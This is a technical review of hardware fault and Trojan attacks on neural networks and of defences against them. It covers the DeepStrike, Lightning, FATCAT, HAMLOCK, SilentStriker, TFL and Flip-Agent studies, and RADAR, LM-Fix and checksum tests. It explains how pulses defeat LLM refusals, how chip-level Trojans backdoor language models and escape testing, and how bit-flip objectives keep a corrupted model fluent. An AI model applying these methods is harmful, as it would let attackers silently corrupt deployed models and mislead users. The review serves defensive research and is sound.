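*DeepStrike* (Luo, Gongye and colleagues, 2021) tested a voltage-drop attack on a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 96.17% accuracy. The attacker did not know the model and could not see its inputs or outputs, but used a voltage sensor, like the one in the *MERCURY* attack, to detect which layer was running. The power-wasting circuits that caused the voltage drops took up 15% of the FPGA's logic, and each drop lasted 10 billionths of a second.

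The second convolutional layer was the most sensitive. Causing 4,500 voltage drops during that layer reduced accuracy by up to 14%, while the same number at random times reduced it much less. The experiment used a hobbyist-grade board as a stand-in for a cloud FPGA, so it shows that an attack can work through the shared power supply, but not that a cloud provider would accept the attacker's circuit.

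Providers commonly ban the simplest power-wasting circuits, which feed their output straight back to their input. Luo and colleagues added a storage element to the loop, and their design passed the standard check. Such loops can leave recognisable signatures in the file that configures the FPGA, and *Hacking the Fabric* (2024) describes another attack that avoids them.

Related attacks target data while it is being transferred. *Deep-Dup* (2020) used power-draining circuits to make a neighbour's accelerator receive duplicates of some weights instead of the correct ones. *FLARE* (2025) disturbed the chip while it was loading a user's circuit, which sent the circuit to the wrong part of the FPGA. *FLARE* was tested on a simple adder, not a neural network.

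### Voltage and clock faults on GPUs

Software can change a GPU's voltage and clock speed, normally to save power. In *Lightning*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021) used these controls to cause faults on three GeForce cards. They assume the attacker is a cloud operator who can't read a customer's protected memory but controls the GPU's driver.

The paper compares faults at random moments with up to ten faults timed to hit the most sensitive activations. The table gives accuracy on a GeForce GTX 1650.

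| Model | Normal accuracy | After random faults | After timed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 98.2% | 94.0% | 26.3% |
| AlexNet | 98.7% | 96.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.6% | 94.1% | 36.0% |
| MobileNet | 98.8% | 92.0% | 35.8% |

Timing therefore matters as much here as the choice of bit does in the simulated attacks on weights. When the researchers also adapted the timing to each input, they made LeNet-5 give a particular wrong answer in 67.9% of attempts.

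The paper assumes that the operator can't see the customer's model, but the search for sensitive activations requires running that model, so a real attacker would need a copy or a close substitute. The models tested were small image classifiers, and the customers' "virtual machines" were containers on a Windows PC. The faults come from running the chip at a voltage too low for its speed, so a chip that prevented this combination of settings would block the attack.

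*Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives newer evidence from a data-centre chip, the GA100 used in NVIDIA's A100. A researcher called Kate worked on a cryptocurrency-mining card with this chip, on which NVIDIA had disabled most of the memory. She caused brief voltage drops that made the chip misread the fuses recording which parts are enabled, and could then raise the usable memory from 8 to 80 gigabytes.

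Finding a voltage drop that worked took between one and 48 hours per card, and she had to attach wires to the circuit board. She attacked the start-up process, not a model, and could repeat it as often as she liked. An attacker who wants to corrupt a particular answer has to act during that inference.

### Pulses against language models and a robot

In the most relevant recent bench study, *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) removed the cooling from two NVIDIA Jetson computers, the Orin Nano and the AGX Thor, and fired electromagnetic pulses at the connections between chip and memory. Both computers encrypt their memory but don't check it for tampering, so a pulse that disturbs a block of encrypted data turns at least 16 bytes into random values after decryption.

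On the Orin Nano, the researchers put 100 harmful requests to Llama 3.2 1B and made up to 50 attempts on each. For 97 of the requests, at least one attempt produced an unsafe answer. On the Thor, where their timing was less precise, this happened for 34. The success rate of a single pulse is much lower, because these results count repeated attempts. The models tested had a billion weights.

The Orin Nano also controlled a robot arm through a model that turns camera images into movements. The researchers loaded the model 163 times and fired one pulse during each load. The pulse corrupted the weights in 17% of cases and caused a crash in 1.2%. Of the corrupted models, 59% output invalid numbers, which the robot's software detects, and 33% produced erratic movements. About one pulse in 18 therefore left the robot with a dangerous model until someone restarted it. When the researchers fired a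 pulse during an inference, the arm returned to normal within about two seconds, but in one recording it had already lunged at a person's hand.

These experiments also support some of the simulations. On the Thor, pulses during loading raised the scale factor of a whole weight matrix in Gemma 3 1B from less than 0.001 to at least 2 × 10²², and the matrix stopped contributing to the answer. In each of 11 such cases, at least 98 of 100 answers were identical to those from a software copy with the same matrix set to zero.

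The attacker needs physical access to the device but may not need a laboratory. Horvath and colleagues confirmed that a set-up costing less than $1,000 could cause faults on the Orin Nano, but they did not repeat the full attacks with it.

### Trigger and payload

A hardware Trojan usually combines a trigger circuit, which detects a rare event, with a payload circuit, which then does the harm. Lee and colleagues describe triggers that respond to a rare input, a sequence of inputs or many reads of the same memory address. The payload may change weights, alter results, disturb the clock or drain a battery.

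A Trojan that leaks weights can leave every answer correct, so accuracy tests won't reveal it, but the attacker still has to get the weights off the chip. In one design, the Trojan makes the chip's power use depend on the secret weights, and someone has to record that power use. A slow channel also makes the theft take longer, as it does when a thief sends weights over a network. A Trojan that corrupts results doesn't need to send data to anyone, but users may notice its effect. Most of the accelerator Trojans that Lee and colleagues review corrupt results.

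*SoWaF* (2021) shuffles the weight matrices inside an FPGA accelerator so that a layer passes on the wrong results. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) targets a network whose neurons communicate in short pulses. The network recognised the suits of playing cards with 85% accuracy, but after the trigger it classified every card as hearts.

Newer designs divide the attack between the model and the chip. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) edited image classifiers so that up to three neurons reacted unusually strongly to a mark in the picture, such as a red square. A small circuit in the chip detects this reaction and raises the score of the attacker's chosen class. The attack succeeded almost every time, but the edited model answered correctly on ordinary hardware, so checking its answers there would not expose the attack.

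*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) extended this to language models. The circuit compares up to eight pairs of activations. If every pair is in the expected order, it overwrites a few later activations with unusual values, which the model's edited weights turn into the attacker's response. On Qwen2.5-3B, a trigger in the prompt caused a refusal 99.9% of the time with the Trojan and 3.3% without it. On Llama-2-70B, success rates for three goals ranged from 78% to 96%. In another version, the trigger is a word that the model itself writes, so a filter on the user's prompt would not catch it.

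| Trojan | Effect | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| *SoWaF* | Wrong classifications | Less than 2.36% more logic and 0.61% more delay |
| *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* | The same answer every time | 1 milliwatt, or 0.028% more power |
| *HAMLOCK* | A chosen wrong class | As little as 0.01% more area and power |
| Amgain and colleagues, language-model version | A chosen kind of response | 4 more lookup tables and 0.07% more power |

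The figure of four lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic units, is probably too low. Each table has six inputs, so four could compare at most 24 of the 64 bits at once. The paper also reports that 25.78% of the FPGA's tables are in use without the Trojan and 25.82% with it, a difference of roughly 360 tables. That would still be only 0.15% of the design.

Amgain and colleagues added this circuit to a design for a language model with about 260,000 weights, whereas the models in their attack tests had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion. They estimated power use with design software and did not measure a finished chip. The attacker must supply the accelerator and be able to edit the customer's model. *HAMLOCK* excludes GPUs and acknowledges that nobody has observed widespread incidents of this kind. These studies show that such a Trojan can be designed, but they give no evidence that anyone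 has shipped one.

### How well inspection, testing and sensors work

Inspecting a design before manufacture may reveal suspicious circuits, but it can't reveal ones that the factory adds later. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses a language model to convert design code into lists of numbers, and trains classifiers on more than 17,000 designs to find the module and line that contain a Trojan. The training designs cover four families of Trojan, so the classifiers may miss new kinds. Amgain and colleagues argue that their language-model Trojan would escape an older inspection tool because it lacks the counters and fixed comparisons that the tool learned to recognise, but they give no detection rate.

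Testing a finished chip can catch a Trojan only if a test sets it off or reveals its physical effects. If the trigger is one particular value of k bits, the chance that n random inputs include it is

P = 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ⁿ

The chance that 100,000 random inputs would set off a 32-bit trigger is about one in 43,000. Amgain and colleagues simulated their design with 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs, and the Trojan never acted. That result is weaker than it looks. Each comparison is true for about half of all inputs, so eight independent comparisons would all be true about once in 256 inputs, or almost 200 times in 50,000. The researchers explain that the Trojan also needed a signal that the model was generating text. The random inputs may not have produced that signal at the right moment.

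Testing with ordinary questions might work better. With the refusal Trojan active, four language models' refusal rates on requests without the trigger rose by 1.8 to 7.1 percentage points. Llama-2-70B's rate rose from 1.2% to 7.0%, so an owner who ran 1,000 harmless questions through that model on both chips would expect about 70 refusals from the delivered chip and 12 from trusted hardware. The Trojans that produced negative opinions or harmful answers affected ordinary requests much less.

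| Method | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | Language-model Trojan, in simulation | No activation in 50,000 to 100,000 inputs |
| Checking answers with a tool called BEAT | Trojan that acts from the first token | Detected 93% to 97% of triggered prompts |
| Checking answers with BEAT | Trojan that waits for 32 tokens | Detected 5% to 12% of triggered prompts |
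| Detecting laser faults | Neural networks that compute with light | Attack success fell by 92% to 95% |

BEAT looks for answers that depart from a normal refusal. The figures of 93% to 97% come from tests in which it examined only the first ten tokens and the researchers allowed it to wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts. Its results against the delayed Trojan are therefore little better than chance.

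The laser result, which Hommes and colleagues cite from Nishida and colleagues, is the table's only result for a method that detects forced faults. It concerns optical hardware and provides little evidence about GPUs. On ordinary chips, a sensor could stop the calculation when the supply voltage drops. *FLARE* argues that long attacks on a shared FPGA are more likely to set off such sensors, so its own attack lasts only as long as a circuit takes to load. *FATCAT* recommends using sensors to detect electromagnetic pulses and repeating important operations to compare the results, but Horvath and colleagues tested neither.

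Few detection rates have been published for voltage sensors on neural-network accelerators, so the sensors can't be ranked fairly against inspection and testing. The sensors also address a different problem. They may detect a pulse or a sudden voltage drop, but a Trojan that adds 7 milliwatts to a 10-watt chip would be very hard to distinguish from normal variation.

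## Experiments on faults that leave a model fluent but wrong

Hardware Trojans can make a language model give well-formed answers of the attacker's choice, but someone has to build a circuit into the chip beforehand. An attacker can aim for the same result by changing weights in memory. However, most of the bit-flip searches described earlier find flips that make the model output gibberish. Users notice this at once, and the operator can take the model out of service and reload it.

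A model that gives wrong answers in fluent text can stay in service much longer. If a service answers r requests an hour, a fraction f of its answers are wrong, and the operator takes T hours to notice, then

number of wrong answers = r × f × T

Suppose the service answers 1,000 requests an hour. If it outputs gibberish for five minutes, about 83 people get a useless answer, and hardly any of them will act on it. If it instead gives one user in 100 a wrong answer that looks normal, 7,200 people will have received one after 30 days.

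### An objective with two parts

To keep a damaged model in service, the attacker searches for at most N bit flips that minimise

A(θ′) + λ × B(θ′)

Here θ′ stands for the altered weights. A is high while the model still answers the chosen questions correctly. B is high when the text becomes unnatural or the answers to other questions change, and λ sets how heavily these side effects count.

A search that only raises the model's loss can't keep B low. The loss measures how improbable each token of a normal answer is under the model. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss, so raising the loss also raises perplexity.

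*SilentStriker* gets round this by targeting only the tokens that carry the answer. The researchers had the undamaged model answer two simple questions, then discarded punctuation and words such as pronouns, prepositions and articles. For a question about the world's tallest mountain, this left words such as "Everest" and "Himalayas". The attack then minimises

(Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢ(k))² + perplexity

where pᵢ(k) is the probability that the model gives to key token k at position i of its answer.

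Suppose these probabilities add up to 1.8 and the perplexity is 5, so the total is 8.24. A change that cuts the sum to 0.3 and raises perplexity to 6 lowers the total to 6.09, which helps the attacker. A change that cuts the sum to zero but raises perplexity to 50 raises the total to 50, which is much worse for the attacker.

The attack needs both perplexity and the key tokens. When the researchers left out perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell to zero, but its perplexity rose to 22,000. When they left out the key tokens, accuracy fell only from 65.7% to 63.1%.

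### SilentStriker's fifty flips

In each round, the search tries ten flips at a time in each part of the model, keeps the ten that lower the total most, and recalculates the gradients. Flipping 50 bits in a single round did not do serious damage, but 20 flips over repeated rounds ruined the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B. The main tests used 50 flips on 8-bit models and 100 on 4-bit ones.

The table gives the 8-bit results. A language model, GPT-4o, scored how natural the text was, from 0 to 100.

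| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics | Accuracy on trivia | Naturalness of the mathematics answers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.3% → 12.3% | 66.2% → 10.8% | 78.1 → 60.5 | 24.7 → 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% → 7.6% | 74.8% → 12.6% | 66.0 → 63.0 | 19.5 → 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% → 8.7% | 70.9% → 8.9% | 83.4 → 66.8 | 23.9 → 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 83.2% → 0% | 74.7% → 4.4% | 91.2 → 60.8 | 28.1 → 114.2 |
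| QwQ-32B | 94.7% → 9.1% | 78.5% → 6.2% | 83.8 → 61.2 | 11.0 → 65.7 |

The paper's introduction features Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose naturalness score on mathematics fell least. The researchers also told GPT-4o to score as generously as possible and to ignore errors of fact, logic and coherence. A meaningless text could score between 60 and 80 as long as it contained recognisable phrases.

The sample answers vary in how obviously wrong they are. When asked for the tallest mountain, the damaged model named Mauna Kea in Hawaii, in a normal sentence. Many readers would accept that, especially since Mauna Kea is the tallest mountain when measured from its base on the sea floor. When asked for the boiling point of water, the model wrote that it was looking for a simple answer of around three numbers. Its reply about relativity was a vague sentence about paragraphs. Most users would see that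 something was wrong with both of these replies.

The attack is also easy to detect. Fifty bit flips ruined the model's performance on every task the researchers measured, so an operator who ran a few dozen mathematics problems would notice. *SilentStriker* is good evidence that a ruined model can still write sentences, but weaker evidence that users could be misled for long.

### False answers to chosen questions

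An attacker who wants to escape routine tests has to leave most of a model's answers unchanged. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) tried to change models' answers to just two questions. They wanted the models to name John Adams or William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States, and Mount Chimborazo in Ecuador as the highest mountain.

Their search rewards flips that make the false name more probable and penalizes those that worsen the model's performance on unrelated material, either the multiple-choice test MMLU or text from Wikipedia. As in the same team's *SBFA*, it also rejects flips that take a weight out of range. Finding each flip took about seven minutes on A100 GPUs.

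All three models gave both false answers after 3 to 14 flips in the last layer. The paper doesn't give the undamaged models' scores on other tasks, so for comparison the table uses figures from *SilentStriker*, which tested the same three models.

| Model, 8-bit | Flips | Trivia, undamaged | Trivia, after the attack | Mathematics, undamaged | Mathematics, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
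| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 70.9% | 48% | 76.0% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 74.7% | 52% | 83.2% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 74.8% | 36% | 65.7% | 65% |

The two teams' test settings clearly differed, since flipping bits is unlikely to have improved Qwen's mathematics. DeepSeek's score may also have fallen because Guo and colleagues switched off its reasoning. Still, the trivia scores are so much lower that the attack probably made the models worse at answering many other factual questions.

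A comparison within *TFL* supports this. In the 16-bit version of Qwen, a single flip planted the false president, and the model then scored 49% on trivia. Three flips planted the false mountain and left the trivia score at 62%. The flip for the president seems to have lowered the trivia score by at least 13 percentage points. Making "William" more probable in the last layer may well have made the model name the wrong person in other answers too.

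Implausible false answers took more flips to plant. "Sakiko", a Japanese name unrelated to the question, took eight flips instead of one, and "Mount Anon", which doesn't exist, took 14 instead of three. A plausible name needs fewer flips because the undamaged model already gives it some probability. Users are also less likely to notice a plausible error. Chimborazo's summit, for example, is the point on the Earth's surface farthest from the planet's centre, so a reader might think the false answer is technically correct.

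Without the penalty for side effects, a search of every layer of the DeepSeek model used all 50 allowed flips without planting the answers, and accuracy on mathematics fell to 4%. With the penalty, the attack succeeded with nine flips, and accuracy was 62%. In Llama, however, a search of every layer planted the answers with four flips but reduced the mathematics score to zero even with the penalty.

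Guo and colleagues tested each target question in one fixed wording. Their results don't establish how the models would answer a rephrased question, or whether the method works on advice several sentences long.

### Agents that recommend a brand or choose a tool

An attacker can also tie the change to a trigger, an ordinary word that users are likely to type themselves. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, did this to AI agents that shop online or call other programs, known as tools. In one example, any request for "sneakers" leads the agent to recommend Adidas. The attack, Flip-Agent, minimises

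(error in producing the chosen output when the trigger is present) + λ × (change in the output when it is absent)

The researchers added a term that increases the model's attention to the trigger, and another that keeps the rest of the output in its usual format. An agent works in steps, and a badly formatted result could disrupt the next step.

They made 50 flips in each of six 8-bit models and tested three versions of the attack.

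| What the attacker controls | Where the trigger appears | Success rate | Final answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brand recommended | In the user's request | 93% to 99% | 90% to 100% of requests without the trigger |
| The brand recommended | In results from an earlier step | 22% to 94% | 75% to 95% of inputs without the trigger |
| The tool used | In the input to the step that selects a tool | 67% to 100% | 90% to 98% of all tasks |

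The attack was less reliable when the trigger appeared in an earlier step's results, succeeding between 22% and 61% of the time on five of the six models. Wang and colleagues explain that these results can be more than seven times as long as a user's request, so a single word has less influence.

All six success rates for that version are multiples of one eighteenth, and the figures for unchanged answers are multiples of one twentieth, so the test sets were probably very small. Twenty ordinary requests are enough to show that the agent still works, but a test that small could easily miss a side effect that appears once in 50 requests.

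The attack on tools is the hardest to notice because the user normally still gets the right final answer. For example, the agent might search for a product through Alibaba instead of Walmart and recommend the same shoes. The shop that receives the search gains traffic and can collect the user's queries. An operator would have to examine the record of tool calls, not just the final answers, to detect the attack.

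Bit flips can also weaken a model's refusals, so that it answers harmful requests while its other abilities remain largely intact.

### Are these flips practical?

All three studies assume a white-box attacker who can flip exactly the chosen bits. By the placement formula used earlier, an attacker with a gigabyte of tested memory and as many weak cells as GPUThor found on an RTX A6000 has about a 97% chance of placing one particular bit. For several bits, the estimate depends on how freely the attacker can arrange the model in memory. If the attacker can use any tested page for any bit, the chance of placing them all is almost 90% for four bits and just over 20% for 50. The formula gives a lower estimate because it allots each bit only an equal share of the tested pages. With four bits, each has a 58% chance, and all four together have about one chance in nine. With 50 bits, success is practically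 impossible. Both estimates are too high in one respect, because a weak cell flips in only one direction. Searching only among bits the memory can flip would improve the chances.

Guo and colleagues did try Rowhammer, but on the main memory of an old desktop computer. They found about 5.5 million weak cells and described how to move the model onto them, but gave no success rate for the complete attack.

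The number of flips no longer matters if an attacker can write to memory directly, as in *GPUBreach*. Such an attacker could make all 50 of SilentStriker's changes, or any others.

### Altered weights and a patient with chest pain

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that writes to memory through other parts of the server. NVIDIA was its partner in the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that after the researchers altered a model's weights, the model advised a person with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical help immediately. The researchers also raised a model's estimate of the probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

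Kalaycı (2026) writes in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* that the attacker needs access to either a data processing unit (a card that handles a server's network and storage traffic) or the small controller through which administrators manage the server remotely. Some of the server's protections must also be off. From the data processing unit, the attacker can then read and change code and data in the server's memory.

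Checking the model file beforehand does not prevent this. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium as saying that a component with enough privileges can change the weights after the usual checks have finished. The file on disk is unchanged, but the copy in memory gives different answers.

NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route, 何 reports. This doesn't contradict Eclypsium's account, because the attack requires some protections to be off. The companies disagree about how often operators leave them off, and neither company's statement settles that. NVIDIA did not name the protections in its reply, but one is likely the IOMMU, which is off by default on many computers.

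Confidential computing should also make the attack harder, because an attacker who can't read the weights would struggle to choose useful changes. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that people with privileged access to the infrastructure should not be able to see the weights or decrypted memory, but it excludes side channels and physical attacks from this protection.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Eclypsium sells security products for AI data centres (*ai data center security*), and NVIDIA sells the hardware. According to Kalaycı, two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible.

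The chest-pain answer is unsurprising, because someone who can rewrite all of a model's weights can make it write anything. It is also a single example, so it doesn't establish how reliably the altered model would mislead patients or how well it would answer everything else. The more useful finding is that an attacker can reach the weights through a network card or a management controller, components that people who test models rarely examine.

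### What can stop a wrong output from causing harm

A wrong output does harm only when a person or a machine acts on it. The robot experiment in *FATCAT* measured the effects of acting on wrong outputs more directly than an accuracy test can. The robot's software caught the corrupted models that output invalid numbers, but not those that made the arm move erratically. A separate limit on the arm's speed and force would have made these movements less dangerous, whatever the model output.

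Physical limits work less well when the wrong output lies within the normal range. Suppose a drug pump blocks any dose above 10 units an hour. It would stop a corrupted model's order for 100 units, but would allow an order for 8 even if the patient needs 2. A limit also can't help when the model fails to act. A car's computer can block turns that are too sharp, but if the vision model misses a pedestrian, there is no extreme command to block. A separate sensor that can apply the brakes would help in that case.

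In a car, how long the fault lasts matters just as much. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 0.9 metres between frames from a camera that takes 30 a second. Software that compares several frames may ignore a fault that spoils only one. But if a flipped weight hides the pedestrian in every frame for two seconds, the car travels about 56 metres in that time.

Johnivan's news article *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable* discusses OneFlip, a bit-flip attack whose developers released code that automatically finds which bits to flip. But the article also quotes the research report's conclusion that "the practical risk remains low".

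A human check works when the person has the knowledge and time to object. A doctor who reviews a chatbot's draft would probably reject advice to stay at home with chest pain. The patient may not, because people ask such questions when they don't know the answer. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes Eclypsium's warning that a small change could bias a model towards insecure code, such as code with weaker checks of security certificates. A careful programmer could catch the flaw in review, but unreviewed code would carry it into use.

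A second model can check answers that no person has time to read. It has to run from separate memory, because two programs that share the corrupted weights will make the same mistake. Checking every answer roughly doubles the computing cost if the second model is as large as the first, so an operator may check only a sample. If the operator checks a fraction s of answers and the check recognises every error, the chance that k wrong answers all escape is

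(1 − s)ᵏ

If a random 1% of answers are checked, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 wrong answers is caught, and a 5% chance that none of 300 is. Sampling can therefore expose a fault that misleads many users, but it offers almost no protection against an attacker who needs only one wrong decision, which has a 99% chance of being missed.

For a few dangerous cases, a fixed rule outside the model uses fewer resources and is more reliable. A medical chatbot's software could tell anyone who mentions chest pain to call emergency services, whatever the model writes. Altering the model's weights would not change that rule, but an attacker who controls the server could change both.

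## Tests of methods that detect or absorb corrupted weights

A second model or a fixed rule can stop a wrong answer from causing harm, but it leaves the corrupted weights in place. Other defences deal with the corruption itself by checking the stored weights or the arithmetic, limiting extreme values, changing the model so that no single bit matters much, or locating and repairing the damage.

Researchers have tested many of these defences with random bit flips. Such tests are a good guide to how a defence will handle stray particles and failing memory cells, but they don't reliably predict how it will handle attacks. A detector that finds 95% of random flips may find none of an attacker's, because an attacker who knows which flips it misses can use only those. The defence then works only if those flips do little damage.

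### Checking the stored weights

A checksum is a short number computed from a longer piece of data. The operator computes it from the clean weights, stores it safely and recomputes it later. If the two values differ, the weights have changed.

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) describes a checksum for 8-bit weights that needs only two bits per group of weights. The chip adds up the group and keeps the binary digits of the sum that are worth 128 and 256. Suppose a group holds 5, −3, 12 and 7, with a sum of 21. Flipping the top bit of 5 turns it into −123 and the sum into −107, which changes the digit worth 128. But if the attacker also flips the top bit of −3, turning it into 125, the sum returns to 21 and the checksum misses both changes. RADAR therefore uses a secret key to reverse the signs of some weights before adding them, and forms each group from weights that are far apart in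 memory.

RADAR detected, on average, about 9.5 of ten chosen bit flips in ResNet-18. It then set every weight in the affected groups to zero, which raised accuracy from 0.18% to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and to 66.3% with groups of 128. The undamaged model scored 69.8%. In a simulation with groups of 512, the checks added 1.8% to the running time and took up 5.6 kilobytes, compared with 9.7% and 36.4 kilobytes for a standard error-detecting code.

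Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method but not the key or the grouping. This attacker added ten flips meant to cancel the first ten in the checksum, but the detection rate hardly changed. Liu and Chen later assumed an attacker who knew everything. With two flips, one to do the damage and one to restore the checksum, this attacker defeated RADAR on each of three language models. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose as high as it had without a defence.

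RADAR's repair also did more harm than the faults when random flips were very common. When each bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping in Liu and Chen's trials, undefended models failed at most 3.4% of the time, but all four models failed in every trial with RADAR. At that rate, about one group of 512 weights in seven has a flipped top bit, so the repair sets at least a seventh of the weights to zero.

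Checking a language model's weights every time it uses them can also slow it down. On an NVIDIA H200, Liu and Chen's version of RADAR increased the time to process a prompt by 2% to 5%, but the time to generate each token by up to 131%. The chip reads every weight once to generate a token, and a separate checksum reads them all again.

An operator can save time by checking less often, but the answers given between checks are unprotected. If checks are ten minutes apart and a fault occurs at a random moment, the model runs on damaged weights for five minutes on average. An attacker who can write to memory directly, as in *GPUBreach*, could change the weights just after one check and restore them before the next. Restoring them would be difficult with Rowhammer alone, because a weak cell flips in only one direction.

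*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap by testing the model after each answer, before the user receives it. The model processes a fixed test input, and the software compares the numbers from its last layer with a stored copy. The researchers flipped 500,000 random bits, one at a time, in each of ten language models. With a test input of 200 tokens, they detected 91.1% to 99.8% of the flips, depending on the model, and the tests added 1% to 7.7% to the running time. Five of the ten models fell short of the detection rate of more than 94% given in the abstract.

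The flips that LM-Fix missed were mostly in the lowest bits and did not meaningfully change perplexity, so they matter little as random faults. LM-Fix also detected every attempt in two attacks that used 5 to 25 chosen flips to make a model answer harmful requests. But Tahmasivand and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the test input, and Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) warn in *BitFlipScope* that such an attacker could exploit that knowledge. For example, Llama 3.1 8B looks up each input token in a table of about 128,000 entries. A 200-token test reads at most 200 of them, so it can't detect a change to any other entry.

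### Checking the arithmetic

A checksum over the weights can't detect a multiplier that gives a wrong result. Huang and Abraham introduced a check for this in 1984. When a chip multiplies matrix A by matrix B, the column sums of the product AB must equal the column sums of A multiplied by B. Here is an example, with a slash between the rows:

A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (5 6 / 7 8), AB = (19 22 / 43 50)

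The column sums of A are 4 and 6. Multiplying them by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, which are also the column sums of AB. If a faulty multiplier produces 54 instead of 50 in the second column, that column adds up to 76 instead of 72, so it contains an error of 4.

*V-ABFT* (2026) describes how a second set of sums, which multiplies each entry by its row number, can locate the error. In this example, the second column should give 1 × 22 + 2 × 50 = 122 but gives 130, an error of 8. Dividing 8 by the plain sum's error of 4 gives 2, so the wrong entry is in the second row, and the chip can correct it by subtracting 4.

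The basic check on the product of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes less than a thousandth of the arithmetic of the multiplication itself. It adds a larger share to the running time, partly because the chip also has to move data. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) cites a GPU version that made multiplication 8.89% slower on average.

With floating-point numbers, the two sums can differ even when nothing is wrong. The bfloat16 format can't represent 257, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 258. The check therefore needs a tolerance, and it misses any error smaller than that. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) explains that the textbook formula for the tolerance works for 32-bit numbers but not for bfloat16.

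*Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) set the tolerance by experiment instead. Khosla measured the differences in 20,000 error-free multiplications on an NVIDIA T4 and estimated a tolerance that would cause one false alarm in a million multiplications. At that rate, a model with 32 layers and seven weight matrices per layer would have a false alarm about once in 4,500 passes. He then flipped bits in the product.

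| Flipped bits in the product | Detected |
|---|---|
| One exponent bit | 304 of 400 |
| The sign bit | 156 of 200 |
| One of the four highest fraction bits | 10 of 200 |
| One, two or four of the three lowest fraction bits | 0 of 600 |

Khosla set a target of 90% for exponent bits before the experiment, and the check fell short of it. An early version of the analysis gave an even lower figure because of a programming mistake. Some flips made the difference infinite or not a number (NaN), and the program treated them as normal because the comparison with the tolerance came out false.

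Real faults may be harder to detect than these simulated ones. Khosla reports that Ma and colleagues ran the check with 32-bit numbers on 15 machines known to corrupt data, and it missed the corruption on 14. They thought the errors were small enough to look like rounding.

Chips that multiply integers compute exact sums, so an error check doesn't need a tolerance for rounding. *ReaLM* (2025) still allows some errors through, to avoid repeating calculations when the errors would not harm the model's answers.

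The check cannot detect corrupted weights when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose a bit flip in memory changes the 5 in B to 13. The product becomes (27 22 / 67 50), with column sums of 94 and 72. Multiplying the column sums of A by the altered B also gives 94 and 72, so the check passes. A version that adds up rows could detect the change if the operator had stored the row sums of B before the flip, but those sums would need to be kept somewhere safe.

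### Limiting extreme values

Value clipping replaces any number outside its normal range with the nearest value in that range. If the weights of a layer normally lie between −1 and 1, a weight that jumps from 0.5 to 32,768 becomes 1. The weight is still wrong, but it does much less harm. Other versions clip the activations.

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) compared two clipping methods with the team's own detector, using 1,000 flips. The clipping methods had detection rates of 78.5% and 82.3%, with false-alarm rates of 5.2% and 4.7%. The team's detector had a detection rate of about 93% and a false-alarm rate of just under 4%. The comparison is weak evidence because the team was testing its own detector against competing methods and did not state which models it used for the clipping results.

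Clipping weights does not stop flips that stay within the normal range. In *SBFA*, Guo and colleagues ruined language models with single flips designed to stay within that range. Sign flips can also escape clipping because they leave a weight's size unchanged. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78% to 0% with two sign flips. They report that their attack also gets around defences that reduce each weight to one bit, store weights with redundant codes, or rescale them.

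Clipping activations could reduce the damage from such flips, but the limits have to be loose in language models. Liu and Chen measured a normal activation of 141 in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, so a single limit for that layer would have to allow errors of that size.

### Spreading the influence of large values

*Rotated Robustness* reduces the effect of a bit flip without detecting it. Liu and Chen had found that flips do the most damage in weights that multiply unusually large activations. Their defence spreads each large activation over many positions, so no single weight multiplies all of it.

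The basic step mixes two activations a and b:

(a, b) → ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

Suppose the activations are 6 and 0, and the weights are 0.5 and 0.3. The output is 6 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.3 = 3. The step changes both activations to 4.24 and the weights to 0.566 and 0.141, so the output is still 4.24 × 0.566 + 4.24 × 0.141 = 3. If a flip then changes one weight by 1, the output changes by 4.24 instead of by as much as 6.

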